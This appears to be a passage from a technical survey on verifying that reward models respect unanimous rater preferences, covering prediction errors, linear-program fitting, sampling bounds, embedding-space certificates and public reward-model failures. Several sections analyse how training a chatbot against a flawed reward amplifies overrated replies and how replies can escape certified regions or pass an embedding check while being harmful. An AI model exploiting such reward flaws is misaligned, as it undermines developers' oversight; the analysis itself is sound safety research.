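The strongest objection to these designs is that they guarantee monotonicity only in the scores the head receives, and those scores are predictions. Suppose a fact-checker and an editor judge two answers about a tax deadline. Answer $A$ is correct but hedged, while answer $B$ confidently states a wrong date. If the score predictors have learned to associate a confident tone with quality, they may score $B$ above $A$.

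| | Fact-checker, real | Editor, real | Fact-checker, predicted | Editor, predicted | Reward (average of predictions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer $A$ | 9 | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | 6.25 |
| Answer $B$ | 3 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7.00 |

Both raters prefer $A$, yet $B$ gets the higher reward. The error comes from the predictors, because both predicted scores favor $B$ and any head with the Pareto property must then give $B$ the higher reward. A single inaccurate predictor can also cause this error. If the predictions for the editor were exact and those for the fact-checker were 8 for $A$ and 9.5 for $B$, the averages would be 7.5 and 7.75, and $B$ would still get the higher reward.

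A preference for confident answers is plausible in a real model. *reward-lens* found that ArmoRM favoured the more confident version of an answer, while another reward model, Skywork, penalised it, but two pairs are only weak evidence. RewardBench gives a better idea of how often a nearly monotonic head ranks answers wrongly. On its hard chat comparisons, ArmoRM scored the labelled winner higher 76.8% of the time. Some of the errors may come from the gate's weights and some from the attribute predictions, but the benchmark doesn't separate them.

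More raters make it harder to get every prediction right. If ten predictors each order 95% of unanimous pairs correctly and their errors are independent, all ten are correct on about 60% of those pairs. The head's guarantee doesn't apply to the other 40%, although the head may still order them correctly.

Attribute ratings also cost more to collect than simple comparisons. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) finds that weak attribute predictors can become the system's bottleneck, and proposes training them together with an ordinary single-score reward on the same language model. Under certain assumptions, a higher single score then guarantees a higher minimum for the combined attribute score. But this doesn't guarantee that two answers are ranked correctly, since the answer with the lower minimum may still have the higher actual combined score.

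A limit on the prediction error would restore part of the guarantee. If every predicted score is within $e$ of the real one, then any preference that all raters hold by more than $2e$ also appears in every predicted score, and the head preserves it. Monotonicity also means that the reward for the real scores lies between $f(\hat s-e)$ and $f(\hat s+e)$, where $\hat s$ is the vector of predictions. If these ranges don't overlap for two answers, their order is certain. For the tax answers, the prediction for $B$'s facts is off by 4 points, so $e$ would have to be at least 4, and the ranges would overlap almost completely. Ratings held back from training can show how large the errors usually are, but the guarantee depends on the largest error on any answer the chatbot might produce.

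## Tests on finite sets of comparisons

Solver proofs and monotone designs cover every set of rater scores in some region, but those scores may poorly predict what people think. A developer who has real judgments on a fixed list of outputs can check the network against them directly. This check is exact, takes little compute and works with any network architecture, but it covers only the listed outputs.

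### Checking every pair on a list

Testing the Pareto property on a list of outputs means comparing the rewards in every pair on which all raters agree. A list of 2,000 outputs requires 2,000 runs of the network and at most 1,999,000 comparisons. For monotonicity in an aggregation head, the pairs to compare are instead those with $s\le s'$.

Knowing which pairs are unanimous is harder. The raters must have judged both outputs, and agreement among a few raters may not extend to a larger group. If 80% of a population prefer A to B, five people drawn at random will all prefer A about a third of the time. A network that ranks B higher then conflicts with the preference of all five, even though a fifth of the population prefer B.

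A network can also pass every listed comparison and fail on inputs between the listed ones. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, give an example with five loan applicants. Applicants with longer work contracts never get smaller loans in the data, and a decision tree predicts all five loans correctly. Yet for someone with an income of $30,000, the tree lowers the loan from "high" to "medium" when the contract length rises from 9 to 10.

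### A linear program with slack

The same list can be used to fit a reward that respects the raters' preferences, but a linear reward can't always do this. Suppose three outputs have the one-dimensional embeddings 0, 1 and 2, and the only rater ranks the output at 1 first, the output at 2 second and the output at 0 last. A linear reward either rises or falls along the line, so it can't rank the middle output first.

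Nasipuri and colleagues therefore give each output $a$ its own correction $\varepsilon_a$, called slack, and look for the smallest total slack that satisfies every constraint:

$$\min_{\theta,\varepsilon}\sum_a|\varepsilon_a|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta\cdot(x_a-x_b)+\varepsilon_a-\varepsilon_b\ge\eta,\qquad -1\le\theta_j\le 1.$$

Each pair in which all raters, or a majority, prefer $a$ to $b$ adds one constraint. The margin $\eta$ rules out ties, and the limits on $\theta$ fix the scale of the rewards. For the three outputs and $\eta=1$, the best solution is $\theta=0.5$ with a slack of 1.5 on the middle output. This gives rewards of 0, 2 and 1, which match the rater's preferences.

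Majority preferences can form a cycle, which no reward can fully satisfy. When this happens, the program sorts the outputs by their number of majority defeats and drops every constraint that contradicts this order. It never drops a unanimous preference. If everyone prefers A to B, every output that beats A also beats B, and A beats B too, so B has more defeats.

With slack, the program has a solution for every set of rankings, although theorems rule this out for purely linear rewards. The method also requires solving only one linear program, whereas the Copeland-based rule of Ge and colleagues may require solving thousands.

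The slack is a separate number for each listed output, with no formula for any other, so only $\theta$ can be used to score new outputs. Without the slack, the three outputs get rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the rater's favourite drops to second place.

The $\theta$ that needs the least slack may not be the one that reverses the fewest preferences. In another of the paper's examples, four outputs lie at −3, −2, −1 and 60, and a single rater ranks them in the order −1, −2, 60, −3. The program chooses a slightly negative $\theta$, which reverses four of the six pairs, while any positive $\theta$ reverses only two. A second version of the program therefore adds a penalty to the total slack:

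$$\lambda\sum_{(a,b)}\max\big(0,\;\eta-\theta\cdot(x_a-x_b)\big).$$

This penalises $\theta$ for each constraint it would violate without slack. With $\lambda=30$, the solution has a positive $\theta$, and the total slack rises from 3.03 to 4.95. The penalty depends on the size of each shortfall, so minimising it doesn't always minimise the number of reversals. Minimising that number would require integer variables, which make the program much harder to solve.

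### Results on deliberation data

Nasipuri and colleagues tested both versions on data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind project on democratic deliberation. For each question, five people ranked four statements written by a language model. Each trial used 500 questions and embeddings of 768 numbers. The researchers scored the statements with $\theta$ alone. For comparison, they trained a linear reward with the Bradley-Terry loss. The table shows the share of preferences that each reward reversed.

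| Method | All pairs | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least slack | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Least slack plus penalty | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |
| Bradley-Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |

The paper's introduction reports a 16.12% reduction in violations. This is a drop of 16.12 percentage points, from 17.51% to 1.39%, or a relative reduction of 92%. Most of the drop comes from pairs on which the raters disagreed. On unanimous pairs, the violation rate fell by 1.8 points. The three columns imply that roughly 750 of the 3,000 pairs were unanimous, so Bradley-Terry training reversed about 17 unanimous preferences and the penalised program about three.

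These results are on the same pairs that the rewards were fitted to, and the linear reward had a lot of freedom to fit them. Each question's four statements give three independent differences between embeddings, so 500 questions give 1,500 differences for 768 weights to match. With 250 questions, and so only 750 differences, a linear reward could typically reproduce any rankings, even random ones. Nasipuri and colleagues prove a similar result for a single list. If the embeddings have $d$ numbers and are in general position, then for every possible ranking of up to $d+1$ outputs, there is a linear reward that fits it. A perfect score on such a short list is therefore no evidence of how the reward will treat other outputs.

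Further experiments used compressed embeddings, which leave fewer weights to fit the rankings. The table compares the penalised program (LP) with Bradley-Terry training (BT) in the main experiment and five of the eight compressed settings.

| Questions | Weights | Differences per weight | Unanimous pairs reversed, LP / BT | Other majority pairs reversed, LP / BT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 768 | 2 | 0.4% / 2.2% | 1.7% / 22.7% |
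| 500 | 500 | 3 | 5.1% / 3.3% | 16.1% / 26.4% |
| 100 | 100 | 3 | 5.9% / 5.7% | 17.3% / 29.0% |
| 500 | 250 | 6 | 8.0% / 6.3% | 24.7% / 29.7% |
| 100 | 50 | 6 | 10.0% / 11.1% | 26.8% / 33.4% |
| 100 | 25 | 12 | 13.7% / 14.9% | 32.5% / 36.5% |

The program's violation rates rise steadily with the number of differences per weight, which suggests that the low rates in the main experiment depend heavily on the large number of weights. The program always did better than Bradley-Terry training on majority pairs, but it reversed more unanimous preferences in five of the eight compressed settings. This is probably because the Bradley-Terry loss depends on the vote count, so a 5–0 vote pulls the reward strongly in one direction, while the votes in a 3–2 split nearly cancel. The program applies the same penalty for reversing either kind of pair, so a developer who cares mainly about unanimity could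 raise the penalty on unanimous pairs.

The comparison may also understate what Bradley-Terry training can do. The optimiser ran for at most 100 iterations, and each weight was restricted to between −1 and 1. Hollender and Kraiczy showed, in an example with one rater, that limiting the size of $\theta$ can by itself make Bradley-Terry training reverse a preference.

### Neural networks trained as voting rules

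Nasipuri and colleagues tested only linear rewards. Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2025), in *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, ran similar tests on neural networks that receive every voter's ranking and return the winners of an election. They generated elections with up to 77 voters and seven candidates and computed the winners with plurality (most first places), Borda or Copeland. They then trained three kinds of network to reproduce the results:

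- an ordinary network with four hidden layers of 128 ReLUs
- a convolutional network, which processes the table of rankings like an image
- a network that turns each ranking into a vector and averages the vectors, so that the order of the voters can't matter.

For each axiom, the researchers sampled 400 elections to which it applied and reported the share in which the network satisfied it. Anonymity requires that swapping voters never changes the winners, and neutrality requires that renaming the candidates renames the winners in the same way. For these two axioms, the researchers tried 50 permutations per election and counted the election as a failure if any permutation gave a wrong result.

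High accuracy did not guarantee neutrality or anonymity. The averaging network trained on plurality named the right winners in 95.4% of elections but satisfied neutrality in only 80.5%, although plurality always satisfies it. The other two kinds of network also often violated anonymity. Part of the gap between accuracy and neutrality arises because neutrality requires 50 consistent answers per election, while accuracy requires one correct answer. But if the network had erred independently on each permutation at a rate of 4.6%, only about 10% of elections would have passed, so its errors must cluster in certain elections. Adding relabelled copies of elections to the training data did not reliably improve neutrality or anonymity compared with adding new elections.

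All the networks satisfied the Pareto property in every sampled election. The property is weaker here than for a reward network, because it requires only that a candidate doesn't win if everyone prefers the same other candidate, so the order of the losers doesn't matter. The sample also provides little evidence about large electorates. When voters rank candidates at random, unanimous preferences are so rare in large groups that over 99% of the elections to which the property applies have ten voters or fewer. In a separate experiment, however, networks trained directly to satisfy the axioms also scored 100% on elections in which voters tend to copy each other, which makes agreement possible in larger groups.

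Hornischer and Terzopoulou leave monotonicity for future work. The failures of neutrality should not occur in an aggregation head, because it scores each output separately, without taking its label as input. The gap between accuracy and axiom satisfaction is more worrying, since developers usually judge reward networks by accuracy.

Ciupa, Belle and Komendantskaya (2025), in *Exploring Verification Frameworks for Social Choice Alignment*, propose formally verifying that neural networks that classify moral preferences are robust to small changes in the input. In initial results, they found models that were vulnerable to such changes in morally critical scenarios, and they suggest alternating between verification and training. The work has little bearing on aggregation, because a network can be perfectly robust without following a preference that all raters share, for example by giving every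 input the same class.

### Searching for violations

A tester can also search for a counterexample pair instead of checking a fixed list. Sharma and Wehrheim do this without access to the model's weights. Their method trains a decision tree to imitate the model, uses an SMT solver to look for pairs that violate monotonicity in the tree, and tries those pairs on the model itself. If none violates monotonicity there, the model's outputs on them become new training data for the tree, and the search continues. If the solver finds no violation in the tree, the search stops, but this proves only that the tree is monotonic.

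They compared this guided search with two random methods, each limited to about 1,000 pairs. Adaptive random testing spreads its pairs widely over the input space, and property-based testing generates random pairs with a standard software-testing tool. The 90 models came from nine learning algorithms and ten data sets. Guided search found violations in 68 models, adaptive random testing in 58 and property-based testing in 42. For the ten neural networks, the counts were 8, 6 and 4. Guided search was also faster, but it found no violations in nine models where a random method did. All nine were inaccurate models trained on two difficult data sets, and the trees seem to have approximated them poorly.

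Ten of the models came from LightGBM, a program that builds ensembles of decision trees and has an option meant to make them monotonic. Neither random method found violations in these models, but guided search found violations in two. A model designed to be monotonic can therefore still violate monotonicity, so a short search is a useful check on the implementation.

In the related problem of property testing, a tester must distinguish monotonic functions from functions that are far from monotonic, meaning that a fixed share of their values would have to change to make them monotonic. *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) $n^{1/2}$ queries* (2025) gives a lower bound on the number of queries for functions with $n$ yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. *Testing Monotonicity of Real-Valued Functions on DAGs* (2026) gives a lower bound for real-valued functions on finite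 ordered sets and testers that choose all their queries in advance. In its hard cases, the violations all lie in one of $s$ groups of pairs, and the tester isn't told which. It can detect a violation only by querying both members of a pair in that group. Since $q$ queries contain fewer than $q^2/2$ pairs, the tester needs on the order of $\sqrt{s}$ queries.

These bounds do not matter for a small head. With ten yes-or-no inputs, for example, one can evaluate all 1,024 combinations. For larger heads, a tester may accept a function with a few violations because it is close to monotonic, but those violations can be enough to misdirect the training of a chatbot that uses the reward.

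### What a clean random sample shows

A random sample can limit how common violations are. If a share $p$ of all qualifying pairs violate the property, the chance that $N$ independent random pairs contain no violation is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/N}\approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

The upper limit on the violation rate is about 0.1% for 3,000 clean pairs and 0.75% for Hornischer and Terzopoulou's 400 clean elections. A developer would need three million clean pairs to lower the limit to one in a million.

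At a violation rate of 0.1%, 1,000 fresh pairs contain at least one violation with probability $1-0.999^{1000}\approx 63\%$, and 10,000 fresh pairs almost certainly contain one.

Only pairs to which the property applies count in the formula. If a quarter of pairs are unanimous, as in the deliberation data, raters must judge about 12,000 random pairs to obtain 3,000 unanimous ones.

The pairs also have to be independent, and they aren't if they reuse the same outputs. A list of 78 outputs contains 3,003 pairs, but it is still a sample of only 78 outputs. Suppose 1% of all outputs have rewards so wrong that they violate the property when paired with any ordinary output. About 2% of random pairs then violate the property, but 46% of random 78-output lists contain no faulty outputs. For those lists, all 3,003 pairs would pass, and the formula would wrongly give a limit of 0.1%.

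Reusing a test set causes a similar problem. If 20 candidate networks have a violation rate of 0.1%, each has a 5% chance of passing a test of 3,000 pairs. The chance that at least one passes is about 64% if each network fails on different pairs. A developer who keeps the network that passed can't apply the 95% limit to it and needs new pairs for a final test. The same applies after training on counterexamples found by a test.

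### Why a trained chatbot is not a random sample

Even a perfect random sample represents only the distribution it came from. Training a chatbot on the reward changes that distribution by making replies that the network overrates more common, so the errors that matter most become more frequent after the test.

Suppose that one in 10,000 of the original model's replies is faulty, meaning that every rater ranks it below ordinary replies but the network scores it one point higher than them. A test of 3,000 random pairs contains 6,000 replies, and there is a 55% chance that none of them is faulty. Ideal training with $\beta=10$ then multiplies the odds of a faulty reply by $e^{10}\approx 22{,}000$, which raises the share of faulty replies from 0.01% to about 69%. Milder optimisation has a weaker effect. If the developer samples 1,000 replies from the original model and keeps the one with the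 highest reward, the chosen reply is faulty about 10% of the time.

A sample can still give a guarantee if there is a limit on how far training can shift the distribution. When all rewards lie within one point of each other and $\beta=10$, training multiplies the probability of any reply by at most $e^{10}$. To guarantee that fewer than 1% of replies are faulty after training, fewer than about one in 2.2 million can be faulty before it. Showing this at 95% confidence requires about 6.6 million random replies with no faulty ones among them, and people would have to judge them all.

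Collecting new judgments on replies from the trained chatbot is more practical. These judgments reveal the errors that training has amplified, but they apply only to that chatbot. If the developer corrects the reward and retrains the chatbot, its replies change and the test has to start over.

The same difficulty arises in an aggregation head. If ten rater scores are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, all ten exceed 0.9 in only one input in ten billion, so random tests will almost never include such an input. Training a chatbot to score well with all ten raters moves its scores towards this range. A solver proof over every combination of scores between 0 and 1 includes these inputs.

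## What a certificate covers when the input is text

A solver can cover every combination of ten rater scores because the scores form a ten-dimensional box. Most language reward models read text instead, and nobody can describe every reply a chatbot might give as a box. A proof about such a model has to replace the set of possible texts with something a verifier can handle, and its value depends on how well that replacement matches real replies.

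### From tokens to a reward

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, introduced eight open reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models with the Bradley-Terry loss on 26 million comparisons, and the best 8-billion-parameter version beat every earlier open reward model on seven benchmarks. One version starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, whose dimensions *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists. It turns a prompt and a reply into a reward in four steps:

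1. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a vocabulary of 128,000.
2. Each token becomes a vector of 4,096 numbers.
3. Thirty-two layers update these vectors. In each layer, 32 attention heads mix in information from earlier tokens, and then 14,336 gated units process each token's vector separately.
4. The final vector of the last token is the embedding $h$. The scoring head computes the reward $r = w\cdot h + b$, with 4,096 weights and one constant.

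*CRISP* (2026) uses the same kind of head on two smaller models from the Qwen3 family.

For a text of 500 tokens, the gated units produce about 229 million values and the attention heads compute about 128 million weights. The largest network in the α,β-CROWN results described earlier had 6,244 ReLUs. Another obstacle besides size is that the reward isn't piecewise linear, so the mixed-integer programs for ReLU networks can't represent it exactly. A gated unit passes one weighted sum through a smooth curve and multiplies the result by another weighted sum, and attention also multiplies quantities that both depend on the input.

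### Three kinds of certificate

A developer can prove a property of the scoring head alone, of the whole model on a list of texts, or of the whole model near one text.

| What the proof covers | How to obtain it | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| The scoring head, over a box of embeddings | A formula or a linear program | Which texts have embeddings in the box, and whether the raters' views match the model of them |
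| The whole model, over a list of texts | Run the model on each text | Every text that isn't on the list |
| The whole model, over small changes to one text | Bounds on every layer | Larger changes and all other texts |

The head is easy to check if each rater is a fixed direction $v_i$ in embedding space. Let $d=y-x$ be the difference between two embeddings in a box whose axis $j$ runs from $l_j$ to $u_j$. One linear program determines whether the head respects every unanimous preference of at least $m$:

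$$\min_d\; w\cdot d\quad\text{subject to}\quad v_i\cdot d\ge m\text{ for every rater } i,\qquad |d_j|\le u_j-l_j.$$

If the minimum is positive, every pair in the box passes. The program has only 4,096 unknowns, so solving it is quick.

Verification over a wide box will usually fail, however. Suppose the raters' directions involve 96 coordinates, every coordinate runs from 0 to 1, and the head gives each of the other 4,000 coordinates a weight of 0.01. An output that every rater prefers can then lose 40 points of reward on coordinates that no rater cares about. In Bradley-Terry training, a two-point gap already means a predicted win rate of 88%. But real texts may never differ in the worst direction on all 4,000 coordinates at once, so this failure may not matter in practice.

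### Embeddings that no text produces

Text embeddings reach only a tiny fraction of the embedding space. Halving each axis of a 4,096-dimensional box once divides it into $2^{4096}$ cells, or about $10^{1233}$. There are about $10^{511}$ sequences of 100 tokens, so their embeddings occupy at most about one cell in $10^{722}$. By comparison, five rater scores in ten bins each have only 100,000 combinations, and a laptop can evaluate a small head on all of them.

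A verifier doesn't have to check the cells one by one, and for a linear head it doesn't have to split the box at all. The number of cells matters for interpreting a counterexample, because a point that a solver chooses will almost certainly not be the embedding of any text of ordinary length.

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, ran into this problem with guardrail classifiers, which flag harmful prompts. Such a classifier has the same structure as a reward model, with a transformer followed by a linear head, except that a sigmoid turns the head's output into a score between 0 and 1. They trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and computed the embeddings of 10,000 toxic texts. They then drew a box around these embeddings and asked whether the classifier flags every point in it. Because the head is linear and the sigmoid always rises, only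 the worst corner matters:

$$z_{\min}=\sum_j \min(w_j l_j,\; w_j u_j)+b.$$

If the sigmoid of $z_{\min}$ is above the flagging threshold, so is the score of every point in the box. The calculation takes one pass through the weights and is exact.

Every box Kezins and colleagues tried contained a counterexample. They could not turn these counterexamples back into prompts, because one vector doesn't determine a sequence of tokens. They looked at the original toxic texts instead and found some with scores between 0.002 and 0.070, far below even the lowest threshold of 0.13. These misses are real, but they make the result for the single large box less informative. Any box that contains a misclassified text contains a counterexample, and running the classifier on the 10,000 texts would have revealed it without a proof. Verifying a box adds information only if the classifier correctly classifies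 all the known texts inside it.

### Regions drawn around known texts

A tighter region contains fewer unreachable points, but it also misses more new texts. When Kezins and colleagues drew a box from 9,900 toxic texts and tested it on 100 others, the box contained only 23% of them for the Llama classifier and 83% for GPT-2. Splitting the texts into clusters, each with its own box, raised the Llama figure to at most 28%, but more harmless texts also fell inside the boxes.

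Much of this difference comes from the number of dimensions. A new text from the same source as the 9,900 texts has a $2/9{,}901$ chance, or about 0.02%, of lying outside their range on any one axis. With 4,096 independent axes, the chance that it lies inside the range on all of them is only about 44%. With 768 axes, the number in the smallest GPT-2, it is about 86%. Reaching 95% with 4,096 axes would take about 160,000 texts. Kezins and colleagues also chose the directions of the axes to fit the same texts, which probably lowers coverage further.

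They also tried replacing the box with a mixture of Gaussian distributions. A linear head turns each Gaussian into a one-dimensional normal distribution, so the share above the threshold is easy to calculate. Such a region contained up to 97% of the new toxic texts for the Llama model. However, the certificate is weaker because it shows only that 80% of the fitted distribution lies above the threshold and guarantees nothing about any particular text.

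Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, compared several region designs on two tasks: recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and recognising medical questions. The classifier was a small network that took a 30-number sentence embedding as input. They measured the share of regions on which a verifier could prove that the classifier's answer was right, and the share of new sentences that the regions contained.

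| Region | Robot questions: proved | Robot questions: new sentences inside | Medical: proved | Medical: new sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube around each sentence, half-width 0.005 | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| Cube around each sentence, half-width 0.05 | 0.0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| One box around all sentences, trimmed to exclude other classes | 0.0% | 50.9% | 0.0% | 37.1% |
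| Box around reworded versions of each sentence | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |

The smallest cubes can almost always be proved, but they almost never contain other sentences. Boxes built from reworded sentences do better because their shape follows the ways sentences vary. To build one, Casadio and colleagues altered a sentence automatically, embedded the variants, rotated the axes to fit them and enclosed them in a box. They then trained the network on the worst points inside such boxes, and α,β-CROWN proved 88.4% of the medical boxes.

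The share of new sentences includes those in boxes where the proof failed. The new sentences were also automatic variants of the sentences used to draw the boxes, so the test doesn't show how many independently written questions the boxes would contain. Even so, volume is a poor measure of how much text a region covers. The medical boxes in the last row held 28.7% of the new sentences while filling only about $10^{-20}$ per cent of the box that encloses all the training sentences.

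A region can also contain texts that don't belong there. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", and it produced a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation. If that question's embedding falls in a region for robot questions, a proof covering the region guarantees the wrong answer. Casadio and colleagues call the general mismatch between regions and meanings the embedding gap.

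For a reward model, one could draw a box around reworded versions of reply $A$ and another around versions of reply $B$. If the lowest reward in the first box is higher than the highest reward in the second, every version of $A$ in the first box scores higher than every version of $B$ in the second. With a linear head, checking this takes two sums. However, the guarantee covers only one pair of replies, and Boetius and Leue point out that specifications around known inputs cover the input space only sparsely.

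### Proofs through the transformer

A proof about the scoring head does not cover how the transformer produces embeddings. To include the transformer, researchers usually let each word's vector move within a small distance $\epsilon$ and calculate how far the output can move. Attention is the hardest part. Each token gets a query, a key and a value vector. An attention head multiplies queries by keys to get scores, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the values.

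The products cause large errors when both factors vary. If $q$ and $k$ each lie between 0 and 1, then $qk\le q$ and $qk\le k$. At $q=0.9$ and $k=0.1$, the product is 0.09, but the first bound is 0.9 and the second is 0.1. Taking the smaller bound would be better, but $\min(q,k)$ isn't linear, so it is hard to carry through later layers. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, write the minimum as $q-\mathrm{ReLU}(q-k)$ and then apply existing linear bounds for ReLUs. They tested the method on 1,400 problems with ten sentiment classifiers, including TinyBERT, and got tighter bounds than the previous best method on most of them. They describe transformer verification as still at a very early stage.

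The step from scores to weights also loses precision. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives the exact worst case when each score can vary independently within a known range. For $K$ tokens, it is one of $K+1$ combinations of highest and lowest scores, so a computer can find it almost instantly. For small image models that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the share of images with a proof rose from 20.3% to 77.8% at one setting. With all ten digits, it was 1.2%. In a separate test on synthetic attention problems, the method certified 18.0% of cases with 4 tokens, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32 or more, while a chatbot's reply can easily have 500 tokens.

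Even a single attention head is hard to analyse exactly. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that finding a head's worst case over boxes is NP-hard with just two tokens if the query can vary. The paper also develops a tighter approximation. On the 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2, the bounds from CROWN and α-CROWN were typically 4 to 20 times looser than those from this approximation. The Llama-based reward model has 1,024 heads in 32 successive layers, and loose bounds from one layer widen the input ranges for the next.

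Listed word substitutions are easier for one head. Suppose each of 20 positions can hold one of six words, which gives about $3.7\times10^{15}$ texts. With the query fixed, a position contributes a positive weight $e^{s_j}$ and a value $h_j$, and the head's output is $\sum_j e^{s_j}h_j/\sum_j e^{s_j}$. This can exceed a level $\lambda$ exactly when

$$\sum_j\;\max_{\text{words at } j}\; e^{s_j}(h_j-\lambda)>0.$$

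Each position can be maximised separately, so testing one level takes 120 evaluations. If the query token can also change, one repeats the calculation for each option. In a full transformer this shortcut stops working after the first layer, because each later vector depends on several words.

*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) trains a text classifier while limiting both its slope and how quickly the slope changes, which bounds the effect of replacing a word. This increased the share of texts with a correct and provably stable answer by up to 23.4% over earlier methods. For a reward model, such a bound would show that a text's reward stays within a range when a word is replaced. It would establish which of two replies scores higher only if their ranges didn't overlap.

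### Failures of public reward models

Since proofs don't cover whole reward models, the evidence about their behaviour comes from tests. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered pairs of replies from RewardBench in 28 ways that should leave their order unchanged, including paraphrases, typing errors and extra quotation marks. They tested ten leading reward models, and accuracy fell throughout, sometimes to below the 50% expected from guessing. Changing a few words made one of the best models, an earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters, reverse its ranking of two replies.

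In one of the clearest cases, each original pair contains a correct math solution with its answer in a box and a wrong one with its answer under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, accuracy could drop from over 95% to 73%. The mathematics was the same, so the model had apparently relied partly on the format.

They also trained their own reward model with a penalty for giving a text and its paraphrase different scores. On chat, the alterations lowered accuracy by 15.3 points for the ordinary model and by 7.9 points for the penalised one. The penalty lowered accuracy on the unaltered pairs by 3.1 points.

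Length and style have similar effects. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a preference for longer replies among the standard limitations of Bradley-Terry reward models. One explanation, from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), is that if most preferred replies in the data are detailed or polite, training can raise the weight of these features for all prompts, including those where they don't matter. RM-Bench tests this by varying the style of right and wrong replies. According to *RLBFF* (2025), an earlier 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 89.0% on the easy version, where style favours the right reply, and 46.6% on the hard version, where it favours the wrong one. Better data seem to help. In the Skywork benchmarks, Liu and colleagues report an overall RM-Bench score of 64.7 for a later release of that model and 82.6 for the 8-billion-parameter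 Qwen3 version of Skywork-Reward-V2.

Few of these failures are known to violate unanimity, because RewardBench pairs come with one labelled winner instead of separate votes.

| Observation | Is it a violation of the Pareto property? |
|---|---|
| A linear reward reverses a preference that all five participants share | Yes, for those five raters |
| Rewording both replies reverses their order | Yes, on one of the two pairs, if every rater prefers the same reply in both versions |
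| Rewording one reply changes its reward | No, but it violates exact monotonicity if every rater gives both versions the same score |
| The longer of two replies gets more reward | Only if every rater prefers the shorter one |

The first row refers to the deliberation data described earlier. The researchers fitted those linear rewards themselves, so the result doesn't describe a public reward model. The swapped mathematics formats are probably the strongest candidates for real violations in public models, because anyone who cares mainly about the right answer would prefer the same solution after the formats are swapped. Some of the other alterations are less convincing. One puts the comment "# bad" after each line of the correct program and "# good" after each line of the wrong one, and a rater might reasonably mark the correct program down for that.

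A reward model can also be inconsistent about a single output. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) measures how often a reward model for robots rates one recorded attempt as a success under one wording of the goal and as a failure under another. A model that does this is unreliable, but the Pareto property doesn't forbid it because the property concerns two outputs for the same prompt.

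*RewardBench 2* (2025) comes closer to a test of unanimity. Its "Ties" questions have several correct answers, and the benchmark checks whether every correct answer gets a higher reward than every incorrect one. If all raters put correctness first, rewarding an incorrect answer more than a correct one violates unanimity.

In the MultiPref data from the first section, all four raters appear to have chosen the same reply on roughly 2,600 comparisons. A direct test would be to run a public reward model on these about 5,200 texts and count how many of the preferences it reverses, which would take little compute. The result would be a certificate of the second kind, limited to those replies and raters.

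### When training leaves the region

A certificate for the scoring head stays valid while a chatbot trains against the reward model, because the reward model's weights stay fixed. But training changes the chatbot's replies, which may move out of the certified region.

Suppose 1% of the original chatbot's replies have embeddings outside the region, and each of them gets half a point more reward than the rest. By the calculation in the previous section, ideal training with $\beta=10$ raises their share from 1% to 60%. Training therefore favours any uncertified replies that the reward model overrates.

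With a linear head, geometry also explains why training for a higher reward can move replies outside the certified region. The reward is a constant plus the projection of the embedding on $w$, so this training pushes embeddings along $w$. If the region caps this projection at the value for the highest-scoring known text, every reply with a higher reward lies outside. A box with other axes may extend further along $w$, but mainly by including corners far from any known text.

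Wu and colleagues provide indirect evidence that errors outside the training data affect the chatbot. When they used the reward model with the paraphrase penalty to select or improve replies, those replies beat the ones from an ordinary reward model in up to 59% of comparisons. They didn't measure how far the replies had moved in embedding space.

### Withholding the reward outside the region

A developer could respond by checking each reply as it arrives and giving a reward only if its embedding lies in the certified region. The reward model already computes the embedding. Rotating it to the box's axes takes about 17 million multiplications, compared with roughly 8 billion for each token that passes through the model, and checking the result against the box's limits takes 8,192 comparisons. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also an established part of safety engineering. *How to Certify Machine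 Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) reviews 217 papers, with a focus mostly on transport, and treats such detection as a research area alongside formal verification.

If two replies pass the check, the certified property applies to them, however unusual they were before training, because the proof covers every point in the region. Unlike the random samples discussed in the previous section, the proof does not require an estimate of how often such replies occur.

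It is less clear what to do with the replies that fail the check. If they all get a very low reward, the chatbot learns to stay inside the region. But a reply that every rater prefers to anything in the region would also get the lowest reward, so the combined rule violates the Pareto property at the boundary. Leaving the failed replies out of training avoids this error, but the chatbot then learns nothing from them. It is better to send them to human raters and redraw the region. Recertifying a linear head takes almost no time, but collecting the judgments is expensive because in high dimensions a region needs many texts before it contains most new ones. If a region for rewards did no better than the toxicity boxes for Llama, the check would reject more than 70% of ordinary replies before training began.

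The check also examines only the embedding, not the text. A harmful reply can pass if the transformer gives it an embedding similar to that of a good reply, and rewarding only replies that pass can push training toward such cases. Ruling them out would require a proof about the transformer, which current methods can't produce for one this large.

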